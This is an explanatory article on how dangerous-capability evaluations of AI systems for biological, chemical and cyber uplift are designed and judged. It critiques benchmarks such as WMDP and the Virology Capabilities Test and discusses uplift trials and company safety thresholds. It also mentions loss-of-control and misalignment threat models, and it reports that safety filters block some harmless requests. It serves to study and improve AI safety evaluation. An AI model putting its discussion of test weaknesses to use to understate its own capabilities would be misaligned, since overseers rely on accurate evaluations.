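# Judging whether an AI system gives dangerous uplift: which tests count as evidence for biological, chemical, cyber and other threats

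## What has to be shown: uplift, baselines and threat models

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI systems for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer networks, manipulating people on a large scale, and doing harmful work with no person in charge. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), run these tests before they release a new model. Government institutes and independent groups run their own. The companies have committed to stronger safeguards, such as filters on what a model will answer or limits on who may use it, if they find that the model exceeds a threshold they set in advance.

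Getting from a test result to that decision is the hard part. Models now do very well on tests of scientific knowledge. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, reported that models had overtaken human experts on many tests within two years, and that scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum. The speaker also stressed how uncertain the models' actual capabilities remain. A model that scores well on a virology test might make an attack much more likely or hardly more likely at all, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

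### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as answer a question, write a working program or find a flaw in someone else's. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than similar people do without it. The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI. Risk is the likelihood of actual harm, weighted by its severity. It depends on many things besides the model, including how many people want to cause that harm.

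Capability, uplift and added risk do not always occur together. If a model can recite a procedure perfectly, but a search engine turns up the same procedure in ten minutes, the model has the capability and gives no uplift. A system that greatly improves a beginner's chances of success may not help an expert at all. A model can also give uplift without adding much risk, if the publicly available version refuses dangerous requests and the refusals hold. Suppose a trial gives half its participants an AI system and the other half only the internet, and nearly everyone in both groups succeeds. Uplift is then close to zero, but the result is still alarming because the task is easy even without AI, and safeguards on AI models would do little about that.

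Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled study, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They compare how well people perform a particular task with the AI system and without it. If a share *p₁* of the AI group and a share *p₀* of the comparison group succeed, researchers can express the difference as a risk ratio, *p₁* divided by *p₀*, or as an absolute difference, *p₁* minus *p₀*. In statistics, "risk" means the probability of an outcome.

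Judging evidence of uplift requires both the risk ratio and the absolute difference in success rates, along with the raw counts behind them. Suppose one person in 10,000 succeeds without AI and four in 10,000 succeed with it. The risk ratio is 4, so it is true that AI quadruples the chance of success, but the absolute difference is 0.03 percentage points. A trial with 100 people in each group would almost certainly have no successes in either. If success instead rises from 50% to 80%, the ratio is only 1.6, but thirty more people in every hundred can do the task. The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which happens often with hard tasks.

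A trivial uplift can still be a serious risk. If twenty people in the world would attempt the task in the example, the AI system adds 20 × 0.0003, or 0.006, expected successes. That is negligible for most crimes, but for an attack that would kill a million people it comes to 6,000 expected deaths. The risk therefore also depends on how many people would make the attempt and how much harm a success would do, and no trial could measure either.

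### What a testable claim contains

A threat model is a written account of who would do the harm, what steps they would take, and where they now fail. Writing one makes it possible to test by experiment whether an AI model is dangerous, because the writer has to specify the actor, the step, the comparison and the size of the gain.

The actor may be a novice, a trained person or a team of experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most of the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon from replacing rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor for novel weapons. A laboratory trial with beginners doesn't show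 whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the writer warns that officials worried about semi-experts may dismiss a well-run trial with novices, and guesses that the first real offenders will be people who could almost have managed without AI.

A model may help with some steps of an attack and not others, so it matters which step a test measures. A model that finds and explains published papers helps with planning, but it may do nothing for someone whose cultures keep dying. If the threat model is that attackers currently fail at laboratory work, a high score on a literature search test may have no bearing on the danger.

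Whether a model appears to give dangerous uplift can depend on the baseline. OpenAI judges help with biological and chemical weapons against unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021, before capable chatbots. Researchers who run trials more often compare with the current internet minus AI, which is getting harder to arrange as ordinary software comes with AI built in. SecureBio counts handling that leakage among the things a trial has to get right. A developer could also compare its new model with the models already on the market. In a hypothetical trial, 5% of trained amateurs succeed at a task with 2021 tools, 20% with last year's model and 22% with the new one. The success rate with the new model is 4.4 times the rate with 2021 tools but only 1.1 times the rate with last year's model, so the developer can truthfully say that the new release adds almost nothing. Ten releases in a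 row that each multiply success by 1.1 will together multiply it by 2.6, even though no single release shows a worrying increase.

Comparing a new model with its rivals is legitimate, though, because restricting access to it prevents little if an equally capable model is already free to download. OpenAI's policy allows the company to lower its own safeguards if a competitor releases a model over the same threshold without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

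Some threats call for a baseline other than a person without AI. For example, OpenAI judges how much a system speeds up AI research partly against its own researchers' output in 2024. When a system acts alone, there is nobody to uplift, so the question is whether it can complete the whole task.

Published policies are vaguest about the size of the gain, and almost no test result can refute a claim that leaves the size unstated. OpenAI's threshold for novices is "meaningful" assistance, with no number attached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, made the same complaint about Anthropic's tests of a later model. Graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model stayed under the relevant threshold, but he could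 not find any statement of what higher number would have put it over.

### Threat categories and capability thresholds

Developers sort severe harms into threat categories and judge each separately, because a model's skill at finding software flaws doesn't show whether it can rescue a failed cell culture. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the acceleration of AI research itself. A risk must meet five conditions to be listed: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, the ability can be measured, the outcome would be severe, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and the risk is "net new". Net new means that the harm was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor with the tools of 2021. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a secondary list for further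 research, in part because OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main list in the April 2025 version. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the policy by August 2026, but in late October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

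OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. It covers cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Manipulation is on this list again, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it. The threshold for severe harm is also far lower. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A claim that a model poses no "severe" risk therefore means different things under the two frameworks.

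Anthropic groups the threats differently. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, where that could do great damage), automated AI research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattack is not one of them, but Anthropic still tests for it, and the September 2026 system card reports those results separately from the evaluations under its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

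A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each category of risk. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. To decide whether a model has reached either level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with trigger scores set in advance. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by outside experts or a laboratory study. The panel weighs all the evidence rather than relying on any single score.

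A threshold is therefore set by policy, and a company can change it without changing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from 2026. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors; it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its own report, Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant uplift but places them below the reworded threshold, so "below the threshold" does not mean "no uplift". A company can also declare a threshold met before evidence from current models shows that it has been. Anthropic did this for AI research in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models, according to a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

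### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

The best-known argument for doubting that AI makes bioweapons much more likely is that building one takes many steps, all of which have to work. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera imagines seven steps with a 50% chance of success at each, which gives a 0.8% chance (0.5⁷, or one in 128) of completing all seven. Olvera argues that AI helps with research, planning and sourcing, but most of the rest is manual work that people learn by doing, so the overall odds stay extremely low.

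If an AI system makes one step certain to succeed for this person, six steps remain and the overall chance doubles to 1.6%. If the system instead raises every step from 50% to 60%, the chance becomes 0.6⁷, or 2.8%, about 3.6 times the starting figure. Slight help on every step adds more here than a complete solution to one, because the 1.2-fold gain at each step multiplies across all seven. Olvera's conclusion still holds in absolute terms, since 2.8% is a low chance, but the relative increase is large. A test of any single step would have shown a gain of only ten percentage points, which a small trial could easily miss.

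Real chains have bottlenecks, so their steps are not equally likely to succeed. If six steps each have a 90% chance of success and a seventh has a 5% chance, the overall chance is 2.7%. Removing one of the easy steps raises it to 3.0%, while removing the hard one raises it to 53%. The value of AI help depends almost entirely on which step it helps with, so a threat model has to specify where people now fail.

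The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are competent and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate at every step is still 50%. But the chance that a randomly chosen person completes all seven steps is 24%, some thirty times the figure that independence gives, because the same competent people keep getting through. Of those who pass the first step, 82% pass the second. The correct calculation multiplies *conditional* probabilities, which are the chances of passing each step among those who completed all the earlier ones. Trials that give every participant fresh materials at every step instead measure each step's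 pass rate across all participants, and multiplying those rates can badly understate the danger.

Retries make the simple calculation even less accurate. An attacker who gets three independent tries at each step has an 87.5% chance of passing it, and a 39% chance of passing all seven. If AI raises the chance of success on each try from 50% to 60%, the chance of passing all seven rises to 63%. The same assistance therefore adds 24 percentage points with retries but only two without them, even though the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is lower with retries (1.6 rather than 3.6).

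Practical constraints limit how many tries an attacker gets, because each one uses materials and time and raises the chance of discovery. Retrying a step also requires knowing that it failed. Olvera points out that someone who skips the checks finds out three steps later, and that the checks add their own delay and danger. Restarting the whole chain helps much less than repeating a single step. Ten complete attempts, each with a 0.8% chance of success, give only a 7.5% chance that at least one succeeds. An AI system that helped people notice failures early could therefore matter more than one that made each attempt slightly more likely to succeed.

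The chain argument shows only that the overall chance of success can be tiny even when an AI system gives impressive help with one step. The calculated chance ranges from under 1% to over 60%, depending on assumptions that nobody has measured for a real attacker. The direct remedy is an end-to-end task trial, in which participants have to complete the whole chain.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Rule-in evidence is evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, and rule-out evidence is evidence that it lacks it. A single test can rarely provide both. For example, a model may need to know how to fix a failed experiment to give useful help. If so, a low score on a test of that knowledge helps rule the danger out. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that the model has the dangerous ability, because the model may lack something else the task requires. OpenAI says in its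 *Frontier Governance Framework* that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

A low score counts as evidence only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to do this as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. SecureBio adds that when the danger could be a pandemic, wrongly ruling it out does far more harm than a false alarm.

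Companies now often can neither show that a model gives dangerous uplift nor rule it out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections against help with weapons. Anthropic called this decision precautionary. The company had not found that the model gave uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds, but the model's better test results meant that the company could no longer confidently rule this out.

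A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is making a decision under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *L* the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the company should act once it thinks the probability is above 0.1%. It can therefore be right to restrict a model it believes is almost certainly harmless. The restriction doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, and the lack of proof is not a reason to dismiss the restriction.

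OpenAI's model Astra went through both stages within a month. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company now believed the model met the threshold. Only the September statement is a finding about what Astra can do, and the further tests could have indicated that it did not meet the threshold. The reason a company can't rule out a capability also matters. Its model may have improved, or its tests may have lacked questions hard enough for the model, in which case the same would be true of almost any strong model.

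### How strong is each kind of evidence?

SecureBio ranks the evidence on biological risk in four levels, from weakest to strongest, and is unusually frank about money.

| Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Little | Does not persuade sceptics or support costly decisions |
| Tests on models | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build; a fraction of that for each new model | The link between scores and real harm is unclear |
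| Real-world uplift studies | Millions of dollars for one large enough to trust; perhaps one a year | A poor design can miss a real effect |
| Incidents and near misses | The harm itself | Hard to show that AI made the difference |

Theoretical argument, which here includes interviews with experts, forecasting exercises and the study of failed plots, brought the first money and researchers into the field. Tests on models range from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in a simulated research environment. SecureBio compares them to test-tube studies in drug development, which are cheaper than clinical trials and better than reasoning alone. SecureBio doesn't give demonstrations, such as a striking chat transcript, a level of their own. They can prove that something is possible, but SecureBio regards them mainly as a way to present evidence gathered by other means.

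Uplift studies rank high as evidence only if researchers do them well. A weekend trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory produces little more than an anecdote, and SecureBio considers only one trial so far, by the research group Active Site, large enough to qualify. SecureBio warns most sharply about null results. If a trial has too few participants, is too short or tests the wrong task, readers can conclude that there is no risk when the trial could never have detected it.

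Incidents are at the top of the ranking, but it is hard to prove uplift from them, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI. SecureBio notes that the inquiries into the anthrax letters in the United States and into the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years even without that complication. Developers now also publish cases that stop short of disaster. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with cyber operations and biological misuse among its seven areas. These cases show that people try to misuse AI, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse, let alone uplift, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says that they aren't typical.

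This ranking is for biology, and the gaps between its levels differ for other threats. When a model attacks a computer network in a test, it acts in the same kind of environment as in a real attack, so the test is much closer to observing the harm than a test in which a model answers questions about cell culture. For persuasion, researchers can measure the effect on people directly, without a laboratory.

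SecureBio argues that critics who dismiss tests on models are asking for a standard of evidence that neither budgets nor release schedules can support. A large trial takes so long that the next generation of models may be out soon after it reports. A fair reply is that cheap evidence is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI lets amateurs develop bioweapons, largely because the tests reveal so little either way. SecureBio also builds such tests, so it is not a neutral party. It proposes using expensive trials to improve the cheap tests. Researchers would record how participants in an uplift study used the AI system, find the points where its advice got them past a problem or misled them, and write test questions that reproduce those points.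 If the scores then correlated with uplift, a few costly trials could calibrate a test that anyone can run on each new model. This is still a proposal, and it depends on several assumptions, including that better answers would have changed what the participants did.

The harm from waiting for a trial's results also depends on whether the company uses safeguards in the meantime. If it releases the model without them, the public is exposed to the risk for a year or more. If it keeps them on, legitimate users may have some harmless requests blocked, as Anthropic acknowledges still happens with the filters on Claude Fable 5.1.

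## Why knowledge tests do not establish uplift

Knowledge tests are the cheapest evidence about biological risk, and companies use them more than any other kind. In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published on their biological safety testing. Question sets with fixed answers and automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came up most often. Their questions differ greatly in how closely they resemble the problems that stop people in a laboratory.

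### How the three main tests work

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options. They began with threat models and worked out what an attacker would have to know at each stage. Because publishing the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. To score a model, the tester shows it the question and the options and records which letter it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25%.

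WMDP's second purpose was to test "unlearning", extra training that removes a body of knowledge from a model. In 2024 Zephyr-7B, a small, freely available model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions. After Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, it scored 29.3%, while its score on a general knowledge exam fell by only 1.5 points. Questions can test unlearning without resembling laboratory work, and Epoch AI thought many of WMDP's questions read like a science quiz.

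FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to test whether models could usefully assist biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, working with DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and correcting laboratory protocols. In the protocol questions, the model has to spot errors that FutureHouse inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI doubted that these resemble the errors people really make, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

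SecureBio designed the VCT to test practical skill. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on problems they had met in their own laboratories. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and the test-taker must explain why or say what to do next. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions with web search and removed any they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

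The VCT is usually scored by requiring the model to select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. SecureBio gave practising virologists the questions within their declared specialities, and they averaged 22.1%.

### How models overtook the experts

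In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on biology tests. By the time of Epoch AI's review, they had passed the experts on nearly all of them. WMDP and LAB-Bench were close to saturated, with scores so near the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between strong models, and both are now useful mainly as history. The VCT stayed useful for longer, although Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, already scored higher than the median virologist.

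| Who took the VCT | Score | Share of experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own specialities | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from SecureBio's tests before OpenAI released the model and was the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, gives a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models, on a par with teams of top virologists. The two accounts do not match, possibly because the test versions or marking methods differed. Epoch AI noted that models do better on the VCT when they write out an answer or choose a single option than when they must select every correct statement. SecureBio also reports separate scores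 for the text-only questions. Two VCT scores are therefore directly comparable only if they come from the same questions and the same answer format.

SecureBio has since written harder and more specific tests. One covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, another covers work on human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, and a third consists of 96 questions on very rare specialist knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, 64.7% and 53.2% on them, above essentially every expert who took them. (One expert did better on the rare-knowledge test, having answered just two questions.)

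Results like these do not by themselves prove that the models would help someone build a weapon. The models would have to give answers the user couldn't get elsewhere, and the user would have to be able to ask the right questions, carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. The score would also have to reflect what the models know, not some quirk of the test. Any of these conditions can fail, though the VCT is less open to these objections than the older tests.

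### Is the answer already a search away?

The objection that a search engine would have turned up the same facts is very strong against WMDP. Li and colleagues said that their biology questions about building an agent mainly test knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find through routine online sources. They had to choose such material because anything harder to find would have been too dangerous to publish. LAB-Bench also draws on published information.

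The objection is much weaker against the VCT, since SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching. The virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they had internet access, according to Epoch AI. SecureBio attributes the models' lead to their having absorbed scattered remarks from papers, online forums and patents, which amounts to having talked to hundreds of specialists. The answer key contains the answers that a few virologists agreed on, and the models are better at predicting those answers than any one virologist.

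A person may not need a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to succeed at a real project. The virologists who scored 22.1% do virology for a living, and at work they ask colleagues, try things and repeat failed experiments, none of which the test allows. A model that outscores them has therefore only been shown to be better at answering these questions alone and in one attempt. Nobody has shown what score would be enough for someone to complete a real project.

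### Who asks the question?

A test question already contains much of an expert's work. In a virology test, the virologist who wrote the question chose the relevant details, described them in the right terms and attached the photograph that shows the problem. A beginner may not know that anything has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong symptom and so give the model a worse question than the one in the test.

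SecureBio accepts this objection in part. It replies that manuals, tutorials and the AI models themselves can take a beginner to the point where an expert's help becomes necessary, and that the VCT covers exactly the problems on which virologists think people fail without such help. That is a reasonable defence of the choice of questions, but no test of the model alone can show whether a beginner would reach that point and recognise it. Users may also score much lower than the model does alone. In one study, novices answering VCT questions with AI help scored 28%, about half of what models scored alone.

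A model's follow-up questions can also draw out the missing details. An assistant that tells a beginner which photograph to take and then interprets it would make up for some of the beginner's ignorance. The VCT doesn't measure this either, because each question already contains everything its writer thought relevant. The test could overstate the help a beginner gets, or understate it if the model is good at getting information from users.

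### Answering and doing

Someone who can write down the right remedy may not be able to carry it out. Some laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Epoch AI points out that multiple-choice questions generally can't test the physical part of this knowledge, such as handling delicate materials. The VCT does test some of the less physical part. For example, a virologist who looks at a picture of dying cells and guesses the cause is using experience that few textbooks contain, but can still put the guess into words. High VCT scores should therefore worry people who thought that unwritten know-how in general would protect against misuse, but should matter less to those who think the main obstacle is manual skill.

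Wrong answers also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test. A model that scores 52% gets nearly half the questions wrong, and a user who follows wrong advice loses materials and perhaps weeks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told the reporters of the Hindustan Times article that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Joe Torres, who worked on a laboratory trial with beginners, said the models in that trial often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers.

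A trained biologist is better able than a novice to recognise a bad answer, discard it and ask again. A high knowledge score may therefore be better evidence of uplift to a semi-expert than to a novice, although companies and journalists usually discuss such scores in connection with novices.

SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model with such scores would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, though every one of them said they did not use language models in their work. Their forecast is some evidence, since they know where experiments go wrong, but they had not tested it by using such a model.

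### Cues, leaks and wrong answer keys

Part of a multiple-choice score can come from the wording of the options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. That rule requires no biology, but it does about as well as gemma-2b-it, a very small Google model that scored 44.0% in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). The model answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

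O'Brien and colleagues also showed three models the answer options without the questions, and removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models still got right. That left 868. If the models had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, or about 20 questions.

A simple correction for guessing shows how much answer cues can inflate a score. Let *k* be the share of questions a model can answer without guessing, and *g* the share of the rest that it gets right by guessing. Its score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For Zephyr-7B's score of 65.5%, ordinary guessing (*g* = 25%) implies that the model could answer 54% of the questions without guessing. If it could also use the longest-answer cue (*g* = 46%), that estimate falls by a third, to 36%. The correction is rough, because cues may work better on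 easy questions.

Removing the answer options makes a test harder. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, requires models to write their own answers, often after finding a source or opening a file. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model. The new tasks are also harder, so cues in the answer options explain only an unknown part of the drop. The VCT is less vulnerable to guessing from cues, because a model that spots one likely answer still has to judge all the other statements.

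Leaked answers, which researchers call contamination, are harder to detect. WMDP's questions are public, so they may end up in the training text of later models, which could then reproduce the letter of the right answer without understanding the biology. The usual check is to compare scores on the public questions with scores on similar unpublished ones. Li and colleagues could do this because they had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and the two models they tested in 2024 did about equally well on those and on the public set. If a newer model did much better on the public set, leakage would be the obvious explanation. Without this check, nobody can tell how much of a recent WMDP score comes from memorized answers.

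The answer key can be wrong too. SecureBio noticed some cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key on the VCT, and began to ask how to measure progress in subjects where experts are no longer a reliable standard. A model that knew more than the people who wrote the key would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

### When every strong model passes

If some answers in a test's key are wrong, the highest score a model can reach is below 100%. If a tenth are wrong, a perfect virologist would score about 90%, and two models scoring 88% and 89% might differ greatly in ability without the test showing it. A model can outscore experts and still be far below this maximum. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as saturated because models exceeded the expert average. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since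 the best score at the time was 43.8% and an error rate above 50% in the key was implausible.

As a test saturates, a good result becomes weaker evidence of dangerous uplift. Suppose a judge initially puts the chance that a model gives dangerous uplift at 10%, and a dangerous model has a 95% chance of beating the expert average. If only 10% of harmless models also beat that average, then by Bayes' rule a pass raises the judge's estimate from 10% to 51%. If 80% of them do, a pass raises it only to 12%. These numbers are invented, but something like this happened to WMDP between 2023 and 2025.

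Small differences between models may also be noise. If the VCT's 322 questions are a sample of all the troubleshooting questions virologists might have written, the standard error on a score of 52% is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322), or 2.8 percentage points. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which appears to reflect how much the score varies when the model takes the same questions again. That margin is relevant to how the model does on this particular test, but judging how good it is at virology troubleshooting requires the larger one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI tests, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

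### Does the score measure danger or general ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* breaks it into parts that researchers can check separately: whether the questions cover the subject, whether scores correlate with related abilities but not with unrelated ones, and whether scores predict what happens in real use. A test can give consistent scores and still fail all of these checks.

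The VCT's questions cover practical virology more fully than those of WMDP or LAB-Bench. SecureBio says, however, that the test does not measure hazard as such, because researchers use the techniques it covers every day for good purposes.

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, raises a difficulty with the second. Eleven models answered biology questions and wrote protocols for common laboratory techniques. A program marked the answers against a rubric, and in early checks it did about as well as human experts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and both were old models by the time the report appeared. Scores rose with general reasoning ability, as one would expect if biology questions partly test general intelligence. A higher score may therefore show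 only that a new model is better at everything. Such a model may well be more dangerous too, but in that case the biology test adds little to what the developer already knew.

Knowledge tests can establish uplift only if their scores predict real results, and hardly anyone has checked whether they do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy in written or computer-based tasks may not predict success across a whole laboratory project. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to derive common thresholds for all companies. Their method estimates harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success, and it uses test scores as a guide to how far AI raises the first two. They could produce at least a rough figure for cyberattacks,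 but they found the evidence for biology too limited to set any number.

### What Epoch AI found in the companies' own tests

Epoch AI's review also covered companies' private tests and found them mostly too opaque to judge. Its main example was a trial in which Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a bioweapon with and without Claude Opus 4. The group without the model scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that, which would be 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or said whether scores could exceed 100%, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

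Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. Epoch AI did not think this explained all the missing detail, because companies could safely publish the range of possible scores and how hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance. It added that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had run biological evaluations at all. Outside bodies covered a broader range of models, with more than 30 across RAND's analyses, but they tested less often and did not always name the models.

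Researchers from SecureBio, Stanford and other institutions outside the companies have since proposed a disclosure standard as a remedy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including how it ran them and how the results affected its decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies that standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

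Epoch AI also found that none of the tests, public or private, properly measured bench skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. It was unsure how much weight these obstacles deserve. Virologists who discuss the risks do not treat manual skill as central, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 were largely justified.

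### Low scores and repeated tests

Low scores are better evidence than high scores, because a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, as Li and colleagues pointed out. In the invented example above, failing a test that eight in ten harmless models pass would cut the judge's estimate from 10% to under 3%. But the most capable models no longer fail, so low scores are now reassuring mainly for smaller models, or for models from which a developer has deliberately removed knowledge.

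Refusals can also make a score misleadingly low. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate the model's knowledge, but leaving them out could overstate it, because the questions a model is willing to answer may be the easier ones.

A model can also help with facts it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models did no better than chance on a stricter version of WMDP, which scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare the options. But they did well when given a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model, so the uplift may be small.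 That is true if the person understands the passage, but for a beginner, having a difficult paper explained could be most of the benefit, and a test without search tools would not measure it.

Knowledge tests are also worth running because they can be repeated. A single score is hard to interpret, but a series of scores shows when models change. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard with more than three years of results for models from nine companies, all tested with the same procedure and settings. It can show that a new model is ahead of the trend, or that a test no longer distinguishes between models and needs replacing. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind a SecureBio test of which questions models refuse, adds that studies with people are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. A developer that releases several models a year can run the VCT on each one and reserve trials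 with people for a model that departs from the trend.

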